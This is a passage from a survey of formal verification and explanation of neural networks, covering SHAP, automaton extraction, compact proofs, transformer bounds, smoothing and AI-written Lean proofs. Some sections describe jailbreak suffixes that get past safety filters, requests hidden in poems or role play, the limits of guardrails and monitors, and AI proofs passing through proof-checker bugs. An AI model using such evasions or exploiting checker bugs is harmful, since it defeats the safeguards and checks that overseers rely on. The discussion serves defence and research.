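Other recent work makes similar compromises. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) reports speed-ups of up to ten times on small networks, and relaxes the definition for larger ones to allow verifiers that can't settle every query. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) needs only one query to produce a different type of explanation, but the method's running time rises more steeply with network depth.

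### How heuristic explanations compare

Most explanation tools in use are heuristic. LIME and Anchor, for example, change the input slightly, observe how the output changes and infer which features matter. *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) uses a solver to check such explanations for boosted trees, which add up the scores of many small decision trees.

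In one example, a model classifies a pit viper as a reptile. Anchor's explanation is that the animal has no hair, milk, teeth or fins. A toad in the same dataset also lacks all four, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. The formal explanation needs six features: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail. The model classifies every input with these six features as a reptile.

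On two of the five datasets, more than 99% of Anchor's explanations had a counterexample somewhere in the input space, and on two others more than 80% did. These figures probably overstate the practical problem, because the solver may use any combination of features, including ones that no real animal has, such as feathers, fins and no backbone. A rule that fails only on such an animal could still be useful to a zoologist. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) addresses this by adding background knowledge to the computation. In the bank example, if nobody with a high income ever had a default, a high income alone would guarantee approval. The explanation becomes shorter but depends on the added assumption.

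SHAP, probably the best-known tool, gives each feature a score. It reveals the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much the model's expected output changes when each feature becomes known. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example with two binary features, A and B. The model outputs 1 if A = 1. If A = 0, it outputs 1.5 when B = 1 and −0.5 when B = 0.

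For the input A = 1, B = 1, the output is 1, and A = 1 alone guarantees it. If neither value is known, the expected output is 0.75, the average over the four possible inputs.

- If A comes first, the expected output rises from 0.75 to 1, a change of +0.25.
- If A comes second, B = 1 has already raised it to 1.25, and A lowers it to 1, a change of −0.25.

A's score is therefore 0. B adds 0.5 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, so its score is 0.25. Reading the scores as importance would suggest that only B matters, but B can't change the output while A = 1.

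The arithmetic is right, but it describes averages, and people often want to know what determined the decision. The example is artificial, so it shows that SHAP can mislead in this way but not how often it does. Létoffé and colleagues also work on the formal alternative, so they have a stake in the comparison.

One proposal keeps the Shapley calculation but bases it on the logical definition of an explanation. If a set of features is worth 1 when it guarantees the decision and 0 otherwise, A scores 1 and B scores 0. *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (2026) describes a simpler score, the share of all abductive explanations that contain a given feature. The refused applicant has two abductive explanations. Both contain the guarantor, which scores 1, while income and default each appear in one and score 0.5. Computing this score requires finding all the explanations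 instead of just one.

### Extracting an automaton from a recurrent network

Unlike an explanation of one decision, a finite automaton can sometimes describe the overall behaviour of a network that reads sequences. A recurrent neural network reads one symbol at a time and updates its state, which is a vector of numbers. An automaton also reads one symbol at a time, but it has a small number of states, which a model checker can explore completely.

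*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) extracts automata with L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* relies on being told whether the network accepts a particular string, and whether a proposed automaton matches the network on all strings. If the automaton doesn't match, L* needs a string on which the two differ.

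Suppose a network reads logs from the message agent, with *a* for an approval and *s* for a send, and has learned to accept a log only if no send comes before the first approval. The extraction could go like this:

1. The network accepts the empty log and *a*, and rejects *s*, *sa* and *ss*. L* proposes an automaton with two states, "fine" and "violated", in which any send leads to "violated".
2. This automaton rejects *as*, but the network accepts it, so *as* is a counterexample.
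3. L* now separates logs that already contain an approval from those that don't. The new automaton has three states, "not yet approved", "approved" and "violated", and matches the network.

A model checker can then prove that the automaton never accepts a log with an unapproved send. The formal explanations also apply to the automaton. If it rejects *saa*, the first symbol guarantees the rejection whatever the other two are.

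The equivalence test is the difficult part because there are infinitely many strings. Weiss and colleagues build a second automaton by sorting the network's state vectors into groups and treating each group as a state. They then walk through both automata in parallel. If the two disagree on a string, the program runs the network on it. If the result contradicts the proposed automaton, the string is a counterexample. If it contradicts the second automaton, the grouping is too coarse, so the program splits a group and starts again. The test passes when the two automata agree.

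Every counterexample from this test is therefore a real string on which the automaton and the network differ. A pass is much weaker evidence, because it shows only that two approximations of the network agree. For example, the network might wrongly accept logs that begin with 50 sends followed by an approval. If the test never reaches a string like that, it can pass, and the model checker will then prove a property of the automaton that the network violates.

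Weiss and colleagues state that passing the test doesn't guarantee that the automaton is equivalent to the network. In one of their experiments, the test accepted a two-state automaton that matched its network poorly. The method did well overall on simple languages. They trained 54 networks on randomly generated simple languages, and in 36 cases the extraction recovered exactly the language the network was supposed to learn.

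The counterexamples were useful even when the extraction failed. One network learned to recognise simple email addresses and classified all of its 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly. Within seconds, the method found that the network also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. After 400 seconds, the method still had not produced a good automaton, and its best candidate, with 134 states, was close to random on the training strings. Random sampling found no errors in the same time.

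This suggests using the method mainly to find faults. A small automaton exists only if the network's behaviour is simple, and some tasks, such as recognising balanced brackets at any depth, have no exact finite automaton because they require unlimited memory. The grouping step also needs a state vector of fixed size, which recurrent networks have but transformers, used in current language models, do not.

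### Proofs built from a mechanism

*Mechanistic interpretability* tries to work out from a network's weights which algorithm it has learned. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, use such accounts to shorten proofs about a model's accuracy. (This is Jason Gross, not the Gross who worked on COOL-MC.)

"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies 151 very small transformers trained to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each model has one layer and a single attention head, which takes a weighted mixture of the four inputs. The head learns to give each number about 3.4 times the weight of the number one below it, so 50 gets about 3.4 times the weight of 49 and 12 times the weight of 48. The model then copies the numbers to the output in proportion to these weights,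 so it usually outputs the largest.

The theorem to prove is that the model's accuracy over all inputs is at least some number b. Gross and colleagues measure the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations needed to compute b. These are averages over the 151 models:

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 99.92% | about 140 trillion |
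| Cubic proof | 95.31% | about 34 million |
| Sub-cubic proof | 70.2% | about 2 million |
| Sub-cubic proof without the "mean+diff" trick | 34.9% | about 2 million |

The model has 16.8 million possible inputs, so it can feasibly be run on all of them. This gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding of the model.

The cubic proof uses the model's structure to show that if the model is right on certain simplified sequences, it must also be right on the original. For 7, 50, 12, 30, the simplified sequences contain the largest number (50), the last number (30) and at most one of the others. Many inputs share the same simplified sequences, so the proof avoids most of the checking. The guaranteed accuracy falls because the proof counts an input as wrong whenever the model fails on one of its simplified sequences, even if the model gets the input right.

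The sub-cubic proofs also use the finding that attention grows with the size of the number, so they can treat all sufficiently small numbers together, assuming the worst case among them. The saving would matter more for a larger model, because doubling the range of numbers multiplies the work of the brute-force proof by about 32, the cubic proof by 8 and the sub-cubic proof by 4.

The "mean+diff" trick shows how knowledge of a mechanism can tighten a bound. Suppose a score is f + g, and both parts depend on a setting y:

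| Setting | f | g |
|---|---|---|
| y = 1 | 100 | between −101 and −99 |
| y = 2 | 0 | between −1 and 1 |

Suppose f is 100 for one setting of y and 0 for the other, while g averages −100 and 0 in those settings and never falls more than 1 below its average. Then f + g is never below −1. A proof that takes the worst case of f and g separately gets only 0 − 101 = −101, because it combines f from one setting with g from the other. A proof that uses the fact that g depends mostly on y can first add g's average for each setting to f, which gives 0 both times. It then subtracts the most that g can fall below its average, which gives a bound of −1. On the transformers, this trick doubled the guaranteed accuracy for about the same number of operations.

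Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs needed a more detailed account of the model and gave looser bounds. The bounds also depended on how accurate the account was. Some sub-cubic proofs replace the attention weights with a simplified version that depends only on the size of a number. The closer a model was to this simplification, the tighter its bound tended to be, though with a lot of scatter.

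### Noise

The main obstacle was noise, the small unexplained parts of the weights. A proof has to cover the case where these parts combine in the worst possible way. For example, 100 independent errors of size 0.01 with random signs typically add up to around 0.1 in magnitude, but they could add up to 1. If the right answer leads by 0.5, the model is almost always right, but a worst-case proof fails.

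Worst-case error bounds get looser when errors pass through several matrices in turn. When Gross and colleagues separately simplified each of the matrices that produce the attention weights, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. Multiplying the matrices out first avoids this but makes the proof longer. They suspect that often no short, readable explanation exists for why random errors fail to add up. If so, better interpretability won't solve the problem. They suggest that future work might replace worst-case guarantees with estimates of the typical case, though this would give up the main advantage of a proof.

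Even in these toy models, noise left the accuracy guaranteed by the shortest useful proofs well below the true accuracy. A network with many layers has far more places for errors to accumulate.

### Circuits

Researchers can also use compact proofs to evaluate explanations found by other methods. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a verifier program that takes a model's weights and an explanation and returns a guaranteed bound on the model's performance. A more accurate explanation should give a tighter bound, and a simpler one should give a proof that takes less computation. The paper also lists work from 2024 and 2025 that continues this approach.

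Many explanations in interpretability take the form of a *circuit*, a subnetwork said to perform a particular behaviour. Researchers usually test a circuit by removing the rest of the network and checking on sample inputs that the behaviour survives. A formal guarantee would cover every input in a region:

∀x in R: |circuit(x) − network(x)| ≤ δ

A claim about a circuit can be true, nearly true or false depending on the input region. Suppose someone claims that the first neuron alone computes the output of the small network from earlier, y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2). If x1 lies between 0 and 0.5 and x2 between 0.5 and 1, then x1 − x2 is never positive, so the second neuron is always off and the claim is exactly true. If x1 can go up to 0.6 and x2 keeps the same range, the first neuron's output can differ from y by up to 0.1. If both inputs range from −1 to 1, it can differ by up to 2.

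A guarantee also has to specify what replaces the removed neurons. Setting the second neuron to 0 makes the circuit exact in the first region, but setting it to its average over the full range, 1/3, makes the circuit wrong by 1/3 everywhere in that region. Both replacements are common.

Finding a minimal circuit resembles finding an abductive explanation, with neurons in place of input features. A program can remove neurons one at a time, using a verifier to check whether the guarantee still holds. Unlike with input features, removing one neuron can cancel the error from removing another, so a single pass may miss a smaller circuit.

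### Does a proof give understanding?

A proof can establish that a trained model has some property without explaining how the model works. Running a transformer on all 16.8 million inputs proves its accuracy but explains nothing about how it finds the largest number. Reading through Reluplex's case splits would not teach anyone how an ACAS Xu network chooses its advice. Formal explanations can be just as unhelpful, since a list of 322 fixed features means little to a driver who wants to know why the car misread a sign.

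Proofs can also replace understanding. *Accountable partial understanding* points out that evaluation schemes such as the Common Criteria, a standard for assessing product security, exist because no buyer can fully understand a complex product. The buyer reasonably relies on structured evidence from a third party instead, but still doesn't understand the product.

One argument for explaining models with proofs is that people don't need to read a proof to use its result. A loan applicant can understand "your income and clean record were enough" even if the verifier had to check a million cases to establish it. The proof makes the statement reliable, which matters because fluent explanations are easy to produce. *Accountable partial understanding* warns that a language model's account of its own output may be plausible but have little to do with what caused the output. A formal explanation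 can't be wrong about the model the verifier analysed, though it may be unhelpful.

Gross and colleagues offer a stronger argument, that a proof can be shortened only by using an understanding of the model. The copying step, the part of their models whose proof they couldn't shorten, was also one they didn't fully understand. They also learned some details from the proofs. In one case, replacing a component's values with their average barely changed the bound, which showed that the component hardly depended on the last number in the sequence. However, they had already worked out the main algorithm by ordinary methods, and they say the proofs led to no qualitatively new insights.

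A short proof doesn't always indicate understanding of anything interesting. For example, a network that labels every image "cat" has a very short proof of robustness.

Much of the disagreement disappears if "understanding" a model means being able to predict what it will do in new cases. By that standard, the loan explanation gives complete understanding of the model's decisions for applicants with a high income and no default, and none for other applicants. The account of the transformers does better, since it lets a reader predict the answer for nearly any four numbers and guess which inputs the model is likely to get wrong, such as one 50 and three 49s. The brute-force proof gives the exact accuracy, but a reader has to look up which inputs the model gets wrong.

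## How far proofs reach into large language models

The compact proofs covered one-layer transformers that take four numbers as input. A large language model has dozens of layers and takes thousands of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. No one appears to have proved anything about such a model's output that holds for every prompt. Faster computers would remove only some of the obstacles to such a proof.

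### Size

The main obstacle is the number of possible prompts combined with the computation needed for tight bounds. The number of parameters is a lesser obstacle, since verifiers have handled VGG-16, an image network with 138 million parameters, for changes around a photograph.

Suppose each word of a 20-word prompt can be kept or replaced with one of 5 synonyms. This gives 6²⁰ possible prompts, or about 3.7 × 10¹⁵. A computer running the model on a million prompts per second would need about 116 years to test every prompt, so a verifier has to cover them all at once.

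*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) computes bounds for single attention heads of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. These bounds are typically 4 to 20 times tighter than CROWN's. Bounding one head took a median of 22 seconds with 5 input tokens, 115 seconds with 9 and 382 seconds with 13. The smallest GPT-2 has 144 heads, so a 13-token prompt would take about 15 hours. Each of the 144 results would cover only one head's contribution, not the model's answer.

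*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that SMT solvers and abstract interpretation still apply only to small networks. It forecasts that proofs of individual properties will become feasible for models with billions of parameters.

### Attention

In an attention head, each token produces three lists of numbers, called its query, key and value. To update a token, the head multiplies that token's query with the key of every token it reads to give each one a score. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted sum of the values.

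A ReLU becomes linear once the verifier knows whether it is on or off. A product of two numbers that both depend on the input never does, so the verifier has to enclose it between flat planes. If q and k both lie between −1 and 1, two valid upper limits are

qk ≤ q − k + 1

qk ≤ k − q + 1

Attention multiplies queries by keys, and a verifier can bound each product qk from above with a plane. When q and k both lie between −1 and 1, two such planes are q − k + 1 and k − q + 1. At q = 1 and k = −1, the first gives 3 and the second gives the exact product, −1. At q = k = 0, both give 1, although the product is 0. The earlier method for transformers always used the same plane. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) combines the two by taking the smaller value. The smaller of two numbers a and b equals a − ReLU(a − b), so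 the method can adjust the mixture of planes in the same way that α-CROWN adjusts its slopes.

Researchers disagree about which part of attention makes it hard to verify. Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, attribute the difficulty to the softmax. Given the lowest and highest possible value of each score, their method finds the exact worst-case weighted mixture by testing one more candidate than there are tokens. No method that uses only those limits can give a tighter bound. In a synthetic test, however, the share of cases the method could certify fell from 18% with 4 tokens to 5.3% with 8, 0.7% with 16 and none with 32. The best attacks left a positive margin on average, so many of the cases it failed to certify were probably robust.

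Limits on each score don't capture how the scores move together. If two tokens' scores each range from −1 to 1 but are always equal, each token has a weight of exactly 50%. A verifier that keeps only the limits has to allow any weight from about 12% to 88%.

Ataei's theorems also suggest that the product of query and key is the main difficulty. Finding a head's exact worst case is NP-hard when the query can vary, even with two tokens, each varying within a box. With a fixed query, the worst case takes polynomial time to compute even though the softmax remains, with a median of 0.13 seconds for a GPT-2 head.

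### Depth

Each layer's bounds are computed from the previous layer's, so any looseness grows with depth. A verifier that bounds one operation at a time also combines worst cases that no single input can produce together, as intervals did for the network with two hidden neurons.

A verifier's bounds can be extremely loose in a transformer. Layer normalisation rescales a token's vector by the spread of its numbers, and in GPT-2 each vector has 768 numbers. For small changes around a point where all the numbers are equal, a verifier that bounds each number separately overestimates the worst-case spread by a factor of 767. Ataei shows that choosing better slopes can't remove this kind of overestimate within a single layer of operations.

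Liu and colleagues tested their method on transformers that classify reviews as positive or negative. The property is local robustness when the vector for one word moves by up to a distance ε. With one layer, their method certified about the same distances as the earlier one. With six layers it certified up to 3.6 times as far, so the earlier method must have lost at least that much to slack. These are the average times to find the largest provable distance for one sentence of a film review:

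| Layers | Earlier method | Optimised planes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 s | 5.8 s |
| 2 | 0.17 s | 14.7 s |
| 3 | 1.05 s | 102 s |
| 6 | 11.4 s | 974 s |

### Generation and meaning

A classifier runs once per input, but a language model runs once per token and adds each token to its input. A proof that the next token stays the same doesn't cover the rest of the answer. If two tokens remain possible at a step, the verifier has to follow both, and 40 such steps give about a trillion continuations. Widening the numerical bounds doesn't help, because a tiny change in the scores can replace one word with an unrelated one.

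Even a verifier that overcame these obstacles would need a formal property to check. "Never explains how to build a weapon" is at least as hard to express as a formula as "pedestrian" is, since the same sentence can be part of a chemistry lesson or of instructions for a weapon. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* notes that nobody has an adequate mathematical model of tokens and changes in meaning. Proofs about language models therefore use narrow substitutes, such as "the class stays the same" or "the next token stays the same".

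Some researchers want to replace the transformer with something easier to analyse. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) proposes building on known correspondences between types of transformer and simpler models of computation. A weighted automaton is a state machine that gives each string a number instead of accepting or rejecting it, so it could represent a model's probabilities. As with recurrent networks, a proof about the automaton would cover the transformer only if the two match.

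### The largest transformer so far

GPT-2, with 124 million parameters in 12 layers, appears to be the largest transformer with a published certificate covering the whole model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies that the most likely next token, out of 50,257, stays the same when the numbers representing the prompt move within a small distance. At a distance of 0.002, certification succeeded for 20 of 50 prompts.

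This is not strictly a proof, because the method estimates one error term from measurements and then doubles it for safety. Multiplying by 1.5 instead would raise the success rate to 54%, but the larger factor was chosen to eliminate false certificates near the limit. With doubling, there were none in 150 cases (50 prompts at three distances each). That is good test evidence, but it doesn't rule out a false certificate for a new prompt.

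The method of Liu and colleagues is sound in exact arithmetic. Their models have at most six layers, and they also verified TinyBERT, a compressed language model with four. So the strict proofs cover how a small model classifies a sentence when one word's vector changes slightly.

### From embeddings to sentences

A token's *embedding* is the vector that represents it. Verifiers compute bounds over a continuous range of inputs, so they define a region around the embeddings, but only a few points in that region correspond to actual tokens.

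Suppose each word's embedding has two numbers, with "good" at (0, 0), "great" at (0.3, 0) and "bad" at (0.2, 0.1). These positions are invented, but opposites often do lie close together because they occur in similar sentences. A region of radius 0.1 around "good" contains no other word, so a proof about it covers only one sentence, and running the model once would check that sentence. A region of radius 0.3 contains both "great" and "bad". A correct classifier has to change its answer at "bad", so it is false that the answer stays the same throughout the region, even if the classifier handles every synonym correctly.

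Liu and colleagues suggest that a certificate removes the worry about synonyms within its region. This is true, but whether the region contains any synonyms depends on the embeddings, which someone has to check. Changes to a single word hardly need a proof, because a 20-word sentence and a 50,000-word vocabulary allow about a million variants, and a small classifier can run on all of them.

Proofs over embeddings are useful when many words change at once, provided the engineer starts from the sentences. For the 20-word prompt, the engineer can list the six options for each word and draw a box around their embeddings. A proof for all 20 boxes together covers all 3.7 × 10¹⁵ prompts. A failed proof is harder to interpret because the boxes also contain points that match no word, and the counterexample may be one of those points. For a single attention head, Ataei shows how to compute the exact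 worst case over listed substitutions without boxes.

The gap is wider if one vector represents the whole sentence. SafeNLP, a benchmark in the competition that Ladner and colleagues describe, uses a classifier with 128 hidden units that reads a sentence embedding of 30 numbers. The classifier has fewer than half as many neurons as an ACAS Xu network, but the proof doesn't cover the much larger network that produces the embedding. An engineer can embed 1,000 paraphrases of a question and draw a region around them, but the next paraphrase may fall outside it.

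### Randomised smoothing

Some weaker guarantees work for models of any size because they only require running the model. *Randomised smoothing* takes any classifier, adds random noise to many copies of the input and returns the class that wins most often. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise (from a normal distribution) and let p be the probability of the winning class. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that, if p is above 0.5, no change to the input smaller than

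R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Distance here is the ordinary straight-line distance, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.64 for p = 0.9 and 1.16 for p = 0.99.

The formula comes from a worst case. Moving the input by a distance r shifts the distribution of noisy copies by the same distance. Among classifiers with the same p, the one whose probability drops most has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. Its probability falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which stays above 0.5 as long as r is less than R.

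The exact value of p is unknown, so the method estimates it from samples. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same class, p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, and the radius is 1.23. If 100,000 copies all agree, the radius rises only to 1.91. With the same confidence, the smoothed classifier gives one answer everywhere within that radius of the input. That answer may be wrong, and the guarantee doesn't apply to the original classifier without the noise.

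For text, adding noise to the embeddings brings back the embedding gap. Another version hides words instead. Suppose the classifier sees 5 randomly chosen words of a 20-word prompt, and the output is its most common answer over many draws. If an attacker replaces one word, that word appears in only 25% of the draws, and the rest are unchanged. A class chosen in more than 75% of the draws therefore keeps its majority whatever the new word is. With two replaced words, the class needs about 95%. Three replaced words would appear in 60% of the draws, so no guarantee is possible. The guarantee covers real sentences, but it requires a classifier that is nearly always right after reading a quarter of the prompt.

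### Filters against inserted text

Attackers often get past a safety filter by adding a string of odd-looking tokens to a harmful request. In 2023, Aounon Kumar and colleagues proposed a defence called erase-and-check. To guard against up to 20 tokens added at the end, it runs the filter on the full prompt and on each version with the last 1 to 20 tokens removed. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of these 21 versions. If an attacker added 20 or fewer tokens, one of the versions is the original request, so erase-and-check blocks the prompt whenever the filter would flag that request by itself.

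The guarantee is exact and holds for a filter of any size, but it is relative to the filter's own detection rate. If the filter catches 90% of harmful requests, the defence catches at least 90% of the same requests with endings added. The guarantee does not cover rewordings of those requests.

The number of checks needed depends on where the attacker may insert text. For a 100-token prompt, protecting against one inserted block of up to 20 tokens takes 1,811 checks. If the tokens may be scattered anywhere, it takes more than 5 × 10²⁰ checks. Each check can also raise a false alarm, so a filter that wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts could block up to 21% of harmless prompts after 21 checks.

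### Bounds on a failure rate

Isha Chaudhary, Gagandeep Singh and colleagues certify language models statistically. They define a distribution of prompts, sample prompts from it, judge the model's answers and calculate a confidence interval for the failure rate. For 2 failures in 50 samples, the standard Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 0.5% to 13.7% at 95% confidence. The guarantee covers the average over that distribution and depends on who or what judges the answers.

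Suppose the 3.7 × 10¹⁵ synonym prompts are all equally likely. If a model answers 299 randomly chosen prompts correctly, its failure rate is below 1% with 95% confidence, but it could still fail on up to 37 trillion of the prompts. At a failure rate of 1%, random guessing would find a failing prompt in about 100 tries on average.

The distribution of questions can also change, as it can for an agent's recorded runs. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) calculates the overall failure rate as a weighted sum over subject areas, so a developer can recalculate it when the mix of users' questions changes.

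Showing that a failure rate is very low takes many trials without a failure, so *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) is an attempt to bound the probability of rare harmful outputs more efficiently. Engineers in other fields deliberately sample failures more often than they would occur naturally, then correct the estimate for that bias, but the paper describes adapting such methods to language models as an open challenge.

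*BEAVER* (2025) bounds the probability that a model's response to a given prompt meets a constraint, without sampling. It adds up the model's probabilities for the responses it has checked. Suppose the responses that meet the constraint add up to 0.90 and those that violate it to 0.04, with 0.06 still unchecked. The probability of meeting the constraint must then be between 0.90 and 0.96. A developer who requires 0.85 can accept the prompt, one who requires 0.97 has to reject it, and one who requires 0.95 has to continue the calculation. Each prompt needs its own calculation, and a program must be able to check the constraint.

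### Whether every guardrail can be evaded

All these guarantees leave prompts that an attacker might find. Vassilev (2026), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, argues that this is unavoidable and that some prompt will get past any finite set of guardrails. Apostol Vassilev works at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and the press release by NIST presents the result as a mathematical proof. The proof runs as follows:

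1. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because adding harmless text to one makes a longer one.
2. Take a number n and the statement "no program of length n or less prints the prompt x". There are only finitely many programs that short, so the statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
3. Suppose a checker can prove the statement for some x. Someone can then write a program that goes through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs and prints the first x with a valid proof. Writing down n takes only about log₂ n binary digits, so for a large n this program is shorter than n.
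4. A program shorter than n has now printed x, which contradicts the statement. The checker therefore can't prove the statement for any forbidden prompt.

Vassilev's proof adapts Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, but its conclusion about evasion doesn't follow. The statement it shows to be unprovable is about the length of programs that print a prompt, not whether the prompt breaks the policy. Suppose the policy forbids every prompt that contains the word "bomb". There are infinitely many such prompts, so the theorem applies, yet a one-line program blocks exactly those prompts. The search in step 3 also has to recognise which prompts are forbidden, and a program that can do this is already a perfect guard.

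It may still be right in practice for policies about meaning. Vassilev gives many examples of harmful requests hidden in poems, role play or pictures made of text characters, and cites tests in which attacks on language-model agents nearly always succeeded. The NIST release recommends constantly searching for new attacks, regularly updating guardrails, and limiting the damage when an attack works. This is good advice, and the record of attacks supports it better than the theorem does.

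Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, consider a model that can produce any string. They show that a perfect guard, one that never lets a forbidden output through or stops a permitted one, is possible for such a model exactly when the policy is decidable, meaning that some program always determines correctly whether an output is forbidden. If the policy is decidable, that program is the guard. Conversely, if a perfect guard exists, a program can decide whether an output is forbidden by searching for a prompt that produces it and then running the guard to see whether it blocks the output.

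The policy "never output a 16-digit number" is decidable, but "never output a program that would delete a file if someone ran it" is undecidable if the program may be of any kind and run for any length of time. Every guard for the second policy misclassifies infinitely many outputs, and a guard that blocks every forbidden output also blocks infinitely many permitted ones. Amer and colleagues stress that this sets no minimum average error rate, because the misclassified outputs may almost never occur.

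The same limit applies to agents that write and run code. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no guardrail can block every dangerous program without blocking some harmless ones. The title overstates the theorem, which doesn't rule out proving that a particular program is safe, or blocking some harmless programs to make sure all dangerous ones are stopped.

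*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) shows that running a program that does something forbidden will reveal the violation after finitely many steps, but no finite run can establish that a program will stay safe forever. Its example is a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden action, opening a safe, if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture holds that no such number exists, and nobody has found one below 4 × 10¹⁸. The program will therefore pass any test of practical length, but certifying it would require a proof of the conjecture.

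A monitor on the lock only has to block the command to open the safe if that command comes, so the question doesn't need an answer. Amer and colleagues prove that an exact monitor exists whenever a program can decide which sequences of actions are forbidden. The message agent's rule against sending messages before approval meets this condition.

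## Proving what an AI system writes

Nobody can yet prove how a large language model will respond to every prompt. Checking a single response is often much easier, especially if the response is a computer program. The model can write a proof along with the program, and a small checker can accept or reject the two together. The checker examines only the program and the proof, so nobody has to trust the model.

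### From specification to accepted proof

Suppose a company wants a function that decides how much its refund agent pays out. The function takes the total refunded so far and the amount a customer asks for, and the total must never exceed 1,000. In Lean, a programming language that is also an interactive proof assistant, a person can write the requirement like this:

```
theorem within_limit (total amount : Nat) (h : total ≤ 1000) :
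    total + pay total amount ≤ 1000
```

`Nat` is the type of natural numbers, and `h` is the assumption that the total starts at 1,000 or less. The theorem states that the total is still 1,000 or less after the payment. The AI has to write the function `pay` and a proof of the theorem. One possible run goes like this:

1. The AI writes a function that pays the requested amount if it is at most 1,000, and otherwise pays nothing.
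2. Its proof splits into two cases. If the function pays nothing, the total doesn't change, and Lean accepts that case. In the other case, the AI has to show that total + amount ≤ 1000, knowing only that each of the two is at most 1,000. Lean rejects the proof and returns the unproved case.
3. The AI looks for numbers that break the unproved case. With 900 already refunded and a request for 200, the total would reach 1,100, so the code is wrong.
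4. The AI changes the function to pay only if total + amount ≤ 1000. The unproved statement is now the same as the function's own condition, and Lean accepts the proof.

When the checker rejects an AI's proof, the code may still be correct. Often the AI has just failed to find a valid proof, and it can try again without changing the program. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that writing proofs is one of the best uses for language models because the checker rejects any nonsense they invent.

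Lean turns every proof into elementary steps, and a small part of its code called the kernel checks each step. The AI can therefore use any method to search for a proof. Tools such as Dafny and Verus use an SMT solver to prove most of the steps. This takes less work, but users have to trust the solver, which is a much larger program than the kernel.

### What the user still has to trust

Lean's natural numbers have no upper limit. Suppose the company rewrites the accepted function in a language with 32-bit unsigned integers, which go back to 0 after 4,294,967,295. If a customer who has already received 900 asks for 4,294,967,000, the new function computes a total of 604 and pays the full amount, though the theorem about the Lean version is still true.

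The program that runs must therefore match the program in the proof. The Ethereum Foundation published a list of what must still be trusted without proof in Lean proofs about SP1, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. The list includes the programs that translated SP1's rules and the processor specification into Lean, the theorem statements, and any axioms. For proofs about a program that Lean itself executes, it also includes Lean's runtime, the code that supports the program as it runs. *who watches the watchers* reports a buffer overflow in that runtime, found by fuzzing a verified version of the compression library zlib (testing it with large numbers of generated inputs).

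Proof checkers can have bugs too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean 4.33.1 accepting a very short, bogus proof of the theorem. The bug affected every stable version up to that one, and the developers have since fixed it. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* (2026) mentions another bug, in the kernel, that let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem, the same summer.

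The usual defence against a bug in the kernel is to check the proof again with a separately written one. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that several kernels exist, in different programming languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. The second check matters more when an AI writes the proofs, because a person would rarely stumble on a kernel bug, but an AI that makes thousands of attempts might, and its invalid proof would appear to be correct.

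### Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any n above 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof, which was 129 pages long, in 1995. A reviewer of an earlier version had found a gap that took Wiles a year to repair. In 2024 Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London started a community project to write the proof in Lean, and people expected the project to take years.

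In September 2026 Anthropic announced that a team of Claude agents had completed the proof in 11 days. It has about 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Mathlib, the main community library of Lean proofs. The agents generated about six billion tokens.

The early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The successful run used Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a graph of all the statements and their dependencies so that each agent can see what to prove next. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that agents usually checked that a statement was true before others tried to prove it, which caught several false ones early. Progress was hard to predict, even for the agents. On the fifth morning, they estimated in their plan that the rest of one major component would take one to three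 weeks, but they finished it that evening.

In the Fermat run, people wrote the one-line statement of the theorem and otherwise only commented on priorities or offered encouragement. By contrast, Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* found that Claude Code could complete many complex proof steps alone but needed a human "project manager" for the whole formalisation. The shared graph in the Fermat run seems to have replaced much of that management.

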